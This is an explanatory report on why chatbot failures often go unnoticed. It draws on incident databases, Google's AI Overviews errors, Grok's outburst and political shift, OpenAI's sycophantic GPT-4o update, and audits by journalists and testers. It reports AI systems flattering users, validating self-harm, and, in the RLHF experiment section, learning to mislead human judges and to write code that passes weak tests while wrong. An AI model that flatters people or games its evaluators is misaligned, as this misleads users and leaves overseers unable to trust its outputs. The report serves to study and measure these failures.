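Mengesha and colleagues provide a rare estimate of how much the databases miss. They combined OpenAI's published rates with estimates of how many people used the main chatbots. By their calculation, chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with users seeking support in the United States in 2024, and in about 4 million in 2025. For 2025, they found six matching cases about individuals in the AI Incident Database and, after removing duplicates and general articles, three in the OECD's monitor.

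These numbers are not directly comparable, because many of the recorded cases involve death or injury and presumably very few of the 4 million conversations ended that way. The estimate also assumes that all chatbots respond about as well as ChatGPT. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the databases contain only a tiny fraction of the bad responses. A rising number of recorded cases is also hard to interpret. By this estimate, bad responses increased by a factor of 1.7 while conversations on the subject tripled, so chatbots became safer per conversation even as the total harm grew.

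### Glue on pizza and normal liver tests

In 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Users soon posted some very odd ones, including one that recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza and another that answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* traced the advice about glue to a discussion forum and the answer about rocks to satire that a maker of geological software had republished. Practically nobody had asked about rocks before the screenshots went viral, according to Google, yet the answer became one of the best-known errors of its kind.

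Google also complained of a very large number of faked screenshots, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant. Someone who sees such a screenshot can tell that the advice is wrong, but not whether Google ever gave it. The company suggested repeating the search to check, but a missing summary doesn't prove that the screenshot is fake, because Google may have removed the summary since.

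The health errors that the Guardian reported in January 2026 were much harder to recognize. One summary answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests with a list of numbers. According to Storyboard18, it did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so users could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, also reports a concern that a seriously ill person might skip a follow-up appointment. The summary did not mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

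A patient would have seen a tidy list of figures, some of which may have been right for some people. The list lacked a necessary qualification, which was harder for a layperson to notice than the error in advice to put glue on pizza. The omission came to light because journalists put medical questions to Google and showed the answers to specialists. Even then, Google disputed the findings. *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that Google told the Guardian many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". El Balad reports that Google's internal reviewers considered many of the examples accurate and well sourced.

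Users also had little reason to check. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Andrew Gregory of the Guardian accuses Google of playing down its warnings that AI-generated medical advice may be wrong.

The two episodes differ not only in how easy the errors were to recognize but also in the year and the version of the product. Neither came with a count of people harmed. The Guardian also chose which errors to emphasize, and a newspaper that finds several health errors will probably lead with cancer and liver disease. But the second episode shows that quiet failures can become public if someone looks for them. The OECD's monitor now has an entry for these errors, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), which bases its classification on a news article.

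### Grok's outburst and its gradual shift

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. PolitiFact reports that it also "proudly" embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI said in a statement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, that it noticed the replies that morning and immediately began investigating. The company apologized later that week, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

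Grok's answers to ordinary political questions were also changing, and measuring this took much more work. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under successive versions of Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

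When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the instructions from May. In July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok first named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, then named low fertility rates after Musk complained.

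Someone who asked either question only in July would have had no earlier answer to compare. The reporters could make the comparison because they had the old instructions and could ask the same questions each time. They published their results around the beginning of September, nearly two months after the shift. Whether the shift was a failure depends on the standard. Musk describes Grok as politically neutral, and users who wanted neutrality had grounds for complaint, but others may have thought the later answers were better.

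Some users noticed a change without measuring it. On the day of the antisemitic posts, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had shifted to the right. Grok had recently told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and users can see the slant in such a blunt answer without comparing it to others. But the complaints concerned only the shift to the right, and the Times found that many answers had shifted to the left.

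Grok also differs from most chatbots because its replies on X are public. According to Tech Policy Press, anyone can tag Grok in a post, and its reply then appears in feeds like any other post, so the user does not have to record or share it. If every recognized failure in the invented calculation above were posted automatically, about 450 outlandish and 248 quiet failures would become public, and the ratio would fall from 18 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. This automatic publication could help explain why people complained about Grok's shift at all, and it makes the outburst a poor guide to what would happen in a private chat.

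### Testing the argument

The argument that publicity selects for strange and offensive failures has four premises.

1. A failure becomes public only if somebody recognizes it.
2. People recognize a failure mainly when the answer visibly conflicts with something they know.
3. A recognized failure spreads more easily if it is legible.
4. The harm that a failure does is not tied to how legible it is.

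If all four are true, the failures that become public are a poor guide to how common different failures are and how much harm they do.

Somebody probably has to recognize a failure before it can become public, but that person need not be the user. Doctors recognized the failure in the case of the man who ate bromide, and specialists recognized the failures in the liver summaries. Publicity doesn't prove that a failure happened, though, as the fake screenshots show.

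People often recognize a chatbot's error because the answer visibly conflicts with what they already know. Planned tests can also find errors in answers that look normal, and an injury can lead someone to investigate. Both are less common than noticing at a glance that an answer is absurd, because testing takes a lot of work and an injury involves bad luck.

Most of the evidence that recognizable failures spread more easily is indirect. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases are most likely to include acute, dramatic and novel incidents and least likely to include slow or diffuse ones, but they based this ranking on reasoning rather than measurement. The story about the liver summaries is a partial counterexample, because it spread widely even though the screenshots meant little to most people. Journalists made that failure recognizable by printing the specialists' verdict alongside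 it, but few failures receive that much attention.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. The paper's example, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, was both. Richards and colleagues caution that the number of reports often depends on how much work one prolific submitter has done. The comparison also covers only incidents that somebody reported, so it cannot show how damaging the unreported ones were.

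Whether more obvious failures are also more harmful depends on how they cause harm. Bad advice harms people who believe it, so obvious absurdity offers some protection, and the most obvious failures are often among the least dangerous. Hardly anyone who reads about putting glue on pizza will try it, whereas a patient may well act on a plausible but wrong list of liver values.

Abusive output, such as a threat or a degrading picture, does harm even when everyone can see that it is wrong. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates in January that Grok had posted millions of sexualized images to X within days. That failure was serious as well as dramatic, so publicity was a reasonable guide to its importance. The argument that publicity is a poor guide is therefore much stronger for false or flattering advice than for offensive content.

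Lawsuits are another exception, because they can expose harm that builds up slowly. Mengesha and colleagues describe wrongful-death suits over people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in some cases over thousands of messages, before taking their own lives. No single screenshot could convey such a conversation, but a family's lawyers have a reason to read all of it. A lawsuit still requires a serious injury and someone willing to sue. A man who stopped speaking to his sister on a chatbot's advice has no grounds to sue and may not regret his decision.

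### Repairing only what becomes public

Developers who learn about failures from the public tend to repair the outlandish ones. The next table continues the invented example with a company that repairs 90% of outlandish failures. It then shows what happens if the same repairs also remove 10% of the quiet ones.

| Invented figures | Outlandish | Quiet | Quiet share | Expected to become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
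| Before any repair | 10,000 | 990,000 | 99.0% | 4.75 |
| After repairing 90% of outlandish failures | 1,000 | 990,000 | 99.9% | 0.70 |
| After also removing 10% of quiet failures | 1,000 | 891,000 | 99.9% | 0.67 |

Fixing only outlandish failures reduces the number that become public by 85%, but the total number of failures by less than 1%. A company that judged its product by news coverage would think it had nearly solved the problem.

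The last two rows would look almost identical to the public, yet users would experience 99,000 fewer failures in the last one. A rising quiet share is therefore not bad in itself, since it also rises when a company reduces all kinds of failure but reduces the obvious ones most. It matters more whether repairs for obvious failures also remove quiet ones. If they removed just 1% of the quiet failures, they would prevent 9,900, more than the 9,000 outlandish failures that the company set out to repair.

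Visible errors can point to hidden ones. Google writes that it looked for patterns in the odd results and made more than a dozen technical changes instead of fixing queries one by one. One change limited the use of forum posts in answers that could give misleading advice, which may have removed many bad tips that nobody had noticed. But it would not fix a list of liver values taken from a reputable website without its context.

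Google also reported finding content that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure does not measure how often the overviews are wrong, and a reviewer without medical training could easily approve the liver summary.

The evidence from Grok is mixed too. The Decoder links both the outburst and part of the political shift to an instruction to be "politically incorrect", so the obvious failure was a clue to a quiet one. However, after xAI temporarily withdrew that instruction and the offensive posts stopped, the shift to the right continued, and it sped up when xAI told Grok on 11 July not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

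Some repairs have fixed only part of the failure. After Google stopped recommending glue, a developer searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got the advice again. According to 9to5Google, this time the summary drew on news articles about the original mistake. Google also removed the liver summaries for two of the Guardian's queries, but slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still produced one. Storyboard18 reports that none of the tested variations produced a summary several hours after the Guardian published its follow-up.

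The British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but warned that a question worded differently might still produce a misleading summary, according to DRWF, a diabetes charity. In November 2026, the trust, now called Liver UK (2026), joined other health charities in an open letter to the British government. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients, including those who never realize they have anything to report.

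## Why user approval does not reveal these failures to developers

Chatbot companies can learn about faults from news reports and from user data, such as which answers people liked and whether they came back. These data help developers find failures that users recognize, but a failure that users don't recognize looks like a success in the same data.

### The signals and how they enter training

User approval signals are ratings, votes, return visits and similar data that developers read as signs of quality.

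| Signal | What the user does | How an unrecognized failure can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Rates one answer | A thumbs up, or no rating |
| Side-by-side vote | Picks the better of two answers | A win for the answer that reads better |
| Live comparison (A/B test) | Uses one of two versions, assigned at random | A better score for the version that pleases more |
| Return visits | Comes back the next day or week | A loyal user |

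Developers use these signals both to choose between finished versions and to train new ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes answers, which are scored using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

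User preferences were especially important for GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2024. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima, describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. According to another Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on a personal website, early versions trained heavily in this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe, but people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users.

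### Why an unrecognized failure counts as a success

Suppose users approve of a share *a* of the answers in which they see nothing wrong, and a smaller share *b* of the answers they recognize as failures. If *r* is the share of all answers that are recognized failures, then

approval = *a* − (*a* − *b*) × *r*

Unrecognized failures do not appear in the formula, so approval stays the same no matter how many there are. In the following invented example, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%.

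| Invented figures | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80% | 76% |
| Failures that users recognize | 10% | 4% |
| Failures that users do not recognize | 10% | 20% |
| Approval | 83% | 87% |

The newer version fails more often but wins the comparison. A version with 96% good answers and no unrecognized failures would also score 87%.

The formula assumes that users like an unrecognized failure exactly as much as a good answer, but they may like flattery more. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their conduct, and Anthropic found that conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values received an above-average share of thumbs up. In such cases, more failures can raise approval.

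Approval data still help developers detect code that crashes and answers that are absurd. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The absence of a thumbs-down is much weaker evidence that the answer was good, because users did not react to most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof's judges found in recorded conversations.

Return visits have an advantage over ratings because they come later, when the user may have seen the consequences of an answer. Someone who missed a train because of a chatbot may stop using it, but a user who never learns that the advice was bad does not have that reason to leave. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson says return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The article also describes research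 by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but it still makes frequent visits a doubtful sign that a chatbot is good for someone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For an update planned for April 2025, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

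Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company picked a handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on some users. Users preferred the answers of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI also writes that its offline tests, which it runs without live users, generally looked good and that the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

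Expert testers, whose informal trials OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were less happy with the update. OpenAI writes that some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees gave the Times an account that suggests a clearer warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good ratings. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

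The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained about ChatGPT's extravagant praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". To Vima reports that people on X and Reddit began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. One user asked whether they were among the "smartest, kindest, most morally correct people ever to live", and ChatGPT began its reply by praising their thoughtfulness.

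Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduces an X post from 27 April that shared an image from Reddit and called GPT-4o the "most misaligned model released to date by anyone". Willison mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post from that week, that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, it published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in which it attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". In the longer post, published on 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had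 probably amplified the shift. The post does not compare the update with a version trained without those ratings, so it cannot show how much they contributed.

### What the screenshots caught and what they missed

The approval data did not reveal that HH's flattery was a fault, and HH may even have won the live comparison because of it. Some users in the trial may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, and a good average can hide a minority who hated it. The flattery may also have been hard to recognize in a short trial, because a compliment can seem deserved until users see one in every answer.

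People exposed the fault within days by posting screenshots, but these mainly showed its most extreme examples. Anyone could see that the praise for the cereal café was absurd, and the person who asked for it already knew. Someone who sincerely asked about a more plausible business and received the same encouragement would have had little reason to post the answer.

OpenAI's next step supports this reading. It went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG and which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe as sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about the "last couple of" updates, not just the latest one. But GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. In response to public complaints, OpenAI had replaced an absurdly flattering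 version with one whose flattery was easier to accept.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning as praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These people would have looked like very satisfied customers in the usage data.

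User feedback helped after the release. OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored that weekend. By then, the model had reached many users who recognized the fault and were willing to say so.

### An experiment on training for approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of training on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two small models that are now very old. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

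Developers rarely have people rate every answer during training. They usually train a reward model to predict human judgements and use its predictions instead. For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests.

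The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, using 250 questions per task. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
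|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. People put no less effort into judging the trained model, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on its code.

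After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. It had sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, but now its arguments were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more persuasive. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while earlier ones had typically failed the first test.

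Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training cut off the passages so early that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue better but not to answer correctly.

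Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the full passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have mattered too, so this follow-up does not quite support their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern in this setting.

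They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique published on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They reply that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable imitation of a user who cannot check, but a chatbot that summarizes a document has normally been given the document. The experiment shows that training on the approval of a poorly informed judge can produce more convincing errors,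 but its percentages are a poor guide to commercial chatbots. The repeat suggests that training on approval can work well when the judge has the source, though the model being trained also had the full passage this time, so the improvement was not due to the judge alone.

### What developers have added since

Developers can fairly say that they do not rely on user approval alone. Even in April 2025, OpenAI's training rewarded correctness, and its release process included factual tests and expert review. But the company used hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It has since promised to give experts' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests, and let problems such as hallucination block a release even when live comparisons look good.

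A sycophancy test can find failures that user ratings miss because it doesn't depend on the user's satisfaction. As with Anthropic's paired political requests, a tester can ask the same question twice, change only the opinion the user expresses, and check whether the chatbot's verdict changes too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, while OpenAI was still developing its own when it released HH.

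OpenAI still trains on user preferences, but combines them with other measures. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, uses a router to decide whether a question needs a fast model or a slower one. OpenAI trains the router on users' switches between models, their preferences and measured correctness, according to *Introducing GPT-5*. The company also publishes more about its updates. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it published a system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for a ChatGPT update in August 2026.

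Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The company has also built a test covering everyday stress and relationships, with advice from mental-health professionals. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI measured them itself, and the 99% figure concerns a subject in which the danger is unusually clear.

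Independent researchers have also found improvement. Digital Trends reports that a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs, argues that because the safer models can resist these harms, developers should now have to match those models' safety.

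A model that does well in an automated test through the API, the connection that other software uses, may behave differently in the chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ordinary chat interface, and the results differed widely between the two.

Most of this evidence concerns delusions and crises rather than mild flattery, which some Reddit users suspect has only become harder to detect. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed with "part of that". In a new conversation, she said that it had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT replied, "Broadly, yes." The difference could be flattery, or the evidence could favour the second claim, and one pair of answers is not enough to tell which.

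Approval data can also make a repair look like a mistake. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. The complaints may have been justified, since a colder chatbot can be less helpful to someone in distress. But users might also have complained if they had lost only unearned praise, and a developer cannot distinguish these cases using only ratings and return visits.

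## Who finds the failures that users miss

Satisfied users don't report failures, so other people have to look for them, using knowledge or evidence the users lacked. An expert may know the facts, a tester can ask the chatbot for a second answer or thousands more, and a researcher can find out what people did with the answers. In court, opposing lawyers look for these failures, but most chatbot answers have no one in that role.

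### Experts who know the subject

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized an unusually large expert review of chatbot answers, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions, based on what audiences search for, to every chatbot and asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

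Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions missing from its sources. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had a significant problem in at least one of these areas, and 81% had at least a minor one.

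The 45% figure overestimates what readers would miss. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, but this category included answers with no sources, an omission any reader can see. Gemini raised that share, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, at nearly equal rates across the four chatbots.

Some of the inaccuracies were obvious. Three of the chatbots named Francis as the current pope in late May, a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Other inaccuracies took an expert to recognize. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity listed "key quotes" from a trade union leader and the city council. The journalist who checked the quotes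 found that one was altered and another appeared to be made up.

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how chatbots use their work, so they have an interest in a high failure rate. Hiding the chatbots' names made the comparison fairer but could not remove this interest. However, project teams reviewed every significant problem a journalist flagged. Such a review removes mistaken flags more easily than it finds errors the journalist overlooked.

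The method is slow and expensive. Each journalist rated about 11 answers on average, and by the time the results came out in October, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Between the BBC's own first test in December 2024 and this one, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The second test had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which should have made improvement easier, although the first should have benefited from using mostly paid versions.

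Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership research organisation presented a partial follow-up in January 2026, a replication with similar results. The EBU (2025) had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but its July 2026 event at a United Nations meeting in Geneva still relied on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

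Expert panels can learn little about whether chatbots validate users' opinions when the questions don't come from any particular user. The toolkit BBC/EBU published with the study lists sycophancy among the errors to look for, but a question such as "Who is the Pope?" contains no opinion for a chatbot to agree with.

### A second answer

A tester can catch a chatbot contradicting itself about a family quarrel without knowing who was right. If a man has stopped speaking to his sister, the tester describes the quarrel from the man's side and asks who was more at fault, then opens a new conversation and describes the same events from the sister's side. If the chatbot blames the sister in one conversation and the man in the other, at least one verdict must be wrong.

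Suppose the tester does this with 100 quarrels and gets 200 verdicts. If the chatbot's verdicts didn't depend on who told the story, it would side with the narrator exactly 100 times. If it sides with the narrator 160 times, it must have supported both people in at least 60 quarrels. The tester knows that at least 60 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, but not which ones.

This adds little work, since each test needs only one more answer. Most of the work is in writing two accounts that contain the same facts. The facts must match because a real sister would mention things her brother left out, which might justify a different verdict. The tester should also submit each account more than once, to allow for chance variation in the answers.

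Asking again does not help a user catch a mistake if the chatbot repeats it. If DeepSeek had given 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday all three times, the wrong date would have looked more reliable.

### Test shoppers and thousands of answers

Finding failures that affect a small share of answers requires asking many questions. In September 2026, the American company Podqi tested what happens when people ask chatbots where to shop. Its questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships abroad (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Podqi asked about 151 brands, including Birkenstock and Lululemon, and collected 6,795 answers.

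About 9% of the answers contained a website that Podqi considered risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of these risky answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers. Based on these rounded figures, ChatGPT gave roughly three quarters of all the warnings, and the other two chatbots together warned in only about 3% of their risky answers.

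Podqi has something to gain from alarming results. It sells brands protection against counterfeits, as ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* points out, and it ran the test with Gauge, a company that analyses AI search. Podqi's definition of risk is also broad. According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), 367 of the 718 risky sites were inactive and the other 351 were suspected fakes. A shopper who clicks on a dead link recognizes the failure at once, although a fraudster could register the address later. The reported rates do not separate the two groups, so the share of answers that pointed to a working fake shop could be well below 9%.

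Shoppers who ask a chatbot for a brand's site because they do not know the real address cannot recognize a convincing fake shop in the answer. Some answers presented an unofficial site as the regional shop of a brand that had no shop in that country. Which?, a British consumer group, put 40 questions to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate and risky advice on other subjects, including finance, health and travel.

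A computer can easily ask thousands of questions, but judging the answers takes more work. Podqi had to classify 4,437 websites. The method's weakness is that testers write the questions. Questions about regional sites or foreign delivery produced a risky site 16% of the time, so a test using only these would have had a much worse headline figure. The test also doesn't measure how many real shoppers would have bought anything.

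Large audits can also expose slant, as the Dutch test of voting advice did.

### What people decide afterwards

None of these methods shows whether bad answers change what people do. A randomized trial can, because it assigns people at random to use a chatbot or not, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%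 of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, both no better than the control group.

Testing the models alone would have missed this failure. Some participants left out symptoms, and some did not include the right condition in their answer even though the chatbot had named it. A participant who chose the wrong level of care had no way to tell that the conversation had gone badly. People without a chatbot also made plenty of mistakes, which is evidence against exaggerated fears about medical chatbots.

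Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured decisions and not health. A trial of actual harm would have to be much larger. With the standards used earlier for detecting slant (5% false alarms and 80% power), the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. If a chatbot raised the share of people who got treatment too late from 1% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,750 people in each group to detect it. The researchers would also have to wait for the consequences, by which time the chatbot would probably have changed. Even a positive result would show only that harm had become more common, and usually not which patients the chatbot had harmed.

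### Reading private conversations

Logs record what people ask, including long conversations that no tester would think to write. There are too many conversations for people to read, so companies use classifiers, which are models that assign labels to text. Anthropic used classifiers to study 1.5 million Claude conversations.

A classifier can detect that a chatbot agreed with everything a user wrote, changed its answer without explanation, or became more extreme over 50 messages. But it has only the text, so if a user writes that her colleagues are spying on her and the chatbot agrees, the classifier can label the agreement but cannot determine whether they are spying or whether she believed the answer.

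When failures are rare, most of a classifier's flags can also be false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains seriously harmful flattery, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92% of its flags will be false alarms.

A company can correct for this if people label a sample and measure how often the classifier is wrong:

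true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.089% of conversations, and the formula gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But if the company had measured the false-alarm rate as 1.05% instead of 1%, the formula would give about 0.04%, less than half the true rate. An error that small is easy to make, because measuring a 1% rate precisely takes many labelled conversations.

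The company that runs the chatbot controls the logs. Outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that users have agreed to share, such as those in WildChat, and on what companies choose to publish. Wider access would let outsiders check the companies' figures, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Publishing only totals protects users, but then nobody outside the company can dispute how a particular conversation was labeled.

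### Warnings and verification buttons

All these methods find failures after a user has received the answer, and they rarely help that user. Several researchers have tested whether they can help users notice failures themselves.

Liao and Sundar's experiment on chatty chatbots also tested ways to encourage checking. As McVerry describes it, 477 people who thought they were trying out a health assistant each sent it a question from a prepared list. Every answer was wrong, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was required for some and optional for others. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button.

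Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who only saw the icon. Those who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, a little over half the participants did not click, even though the check was available to them.

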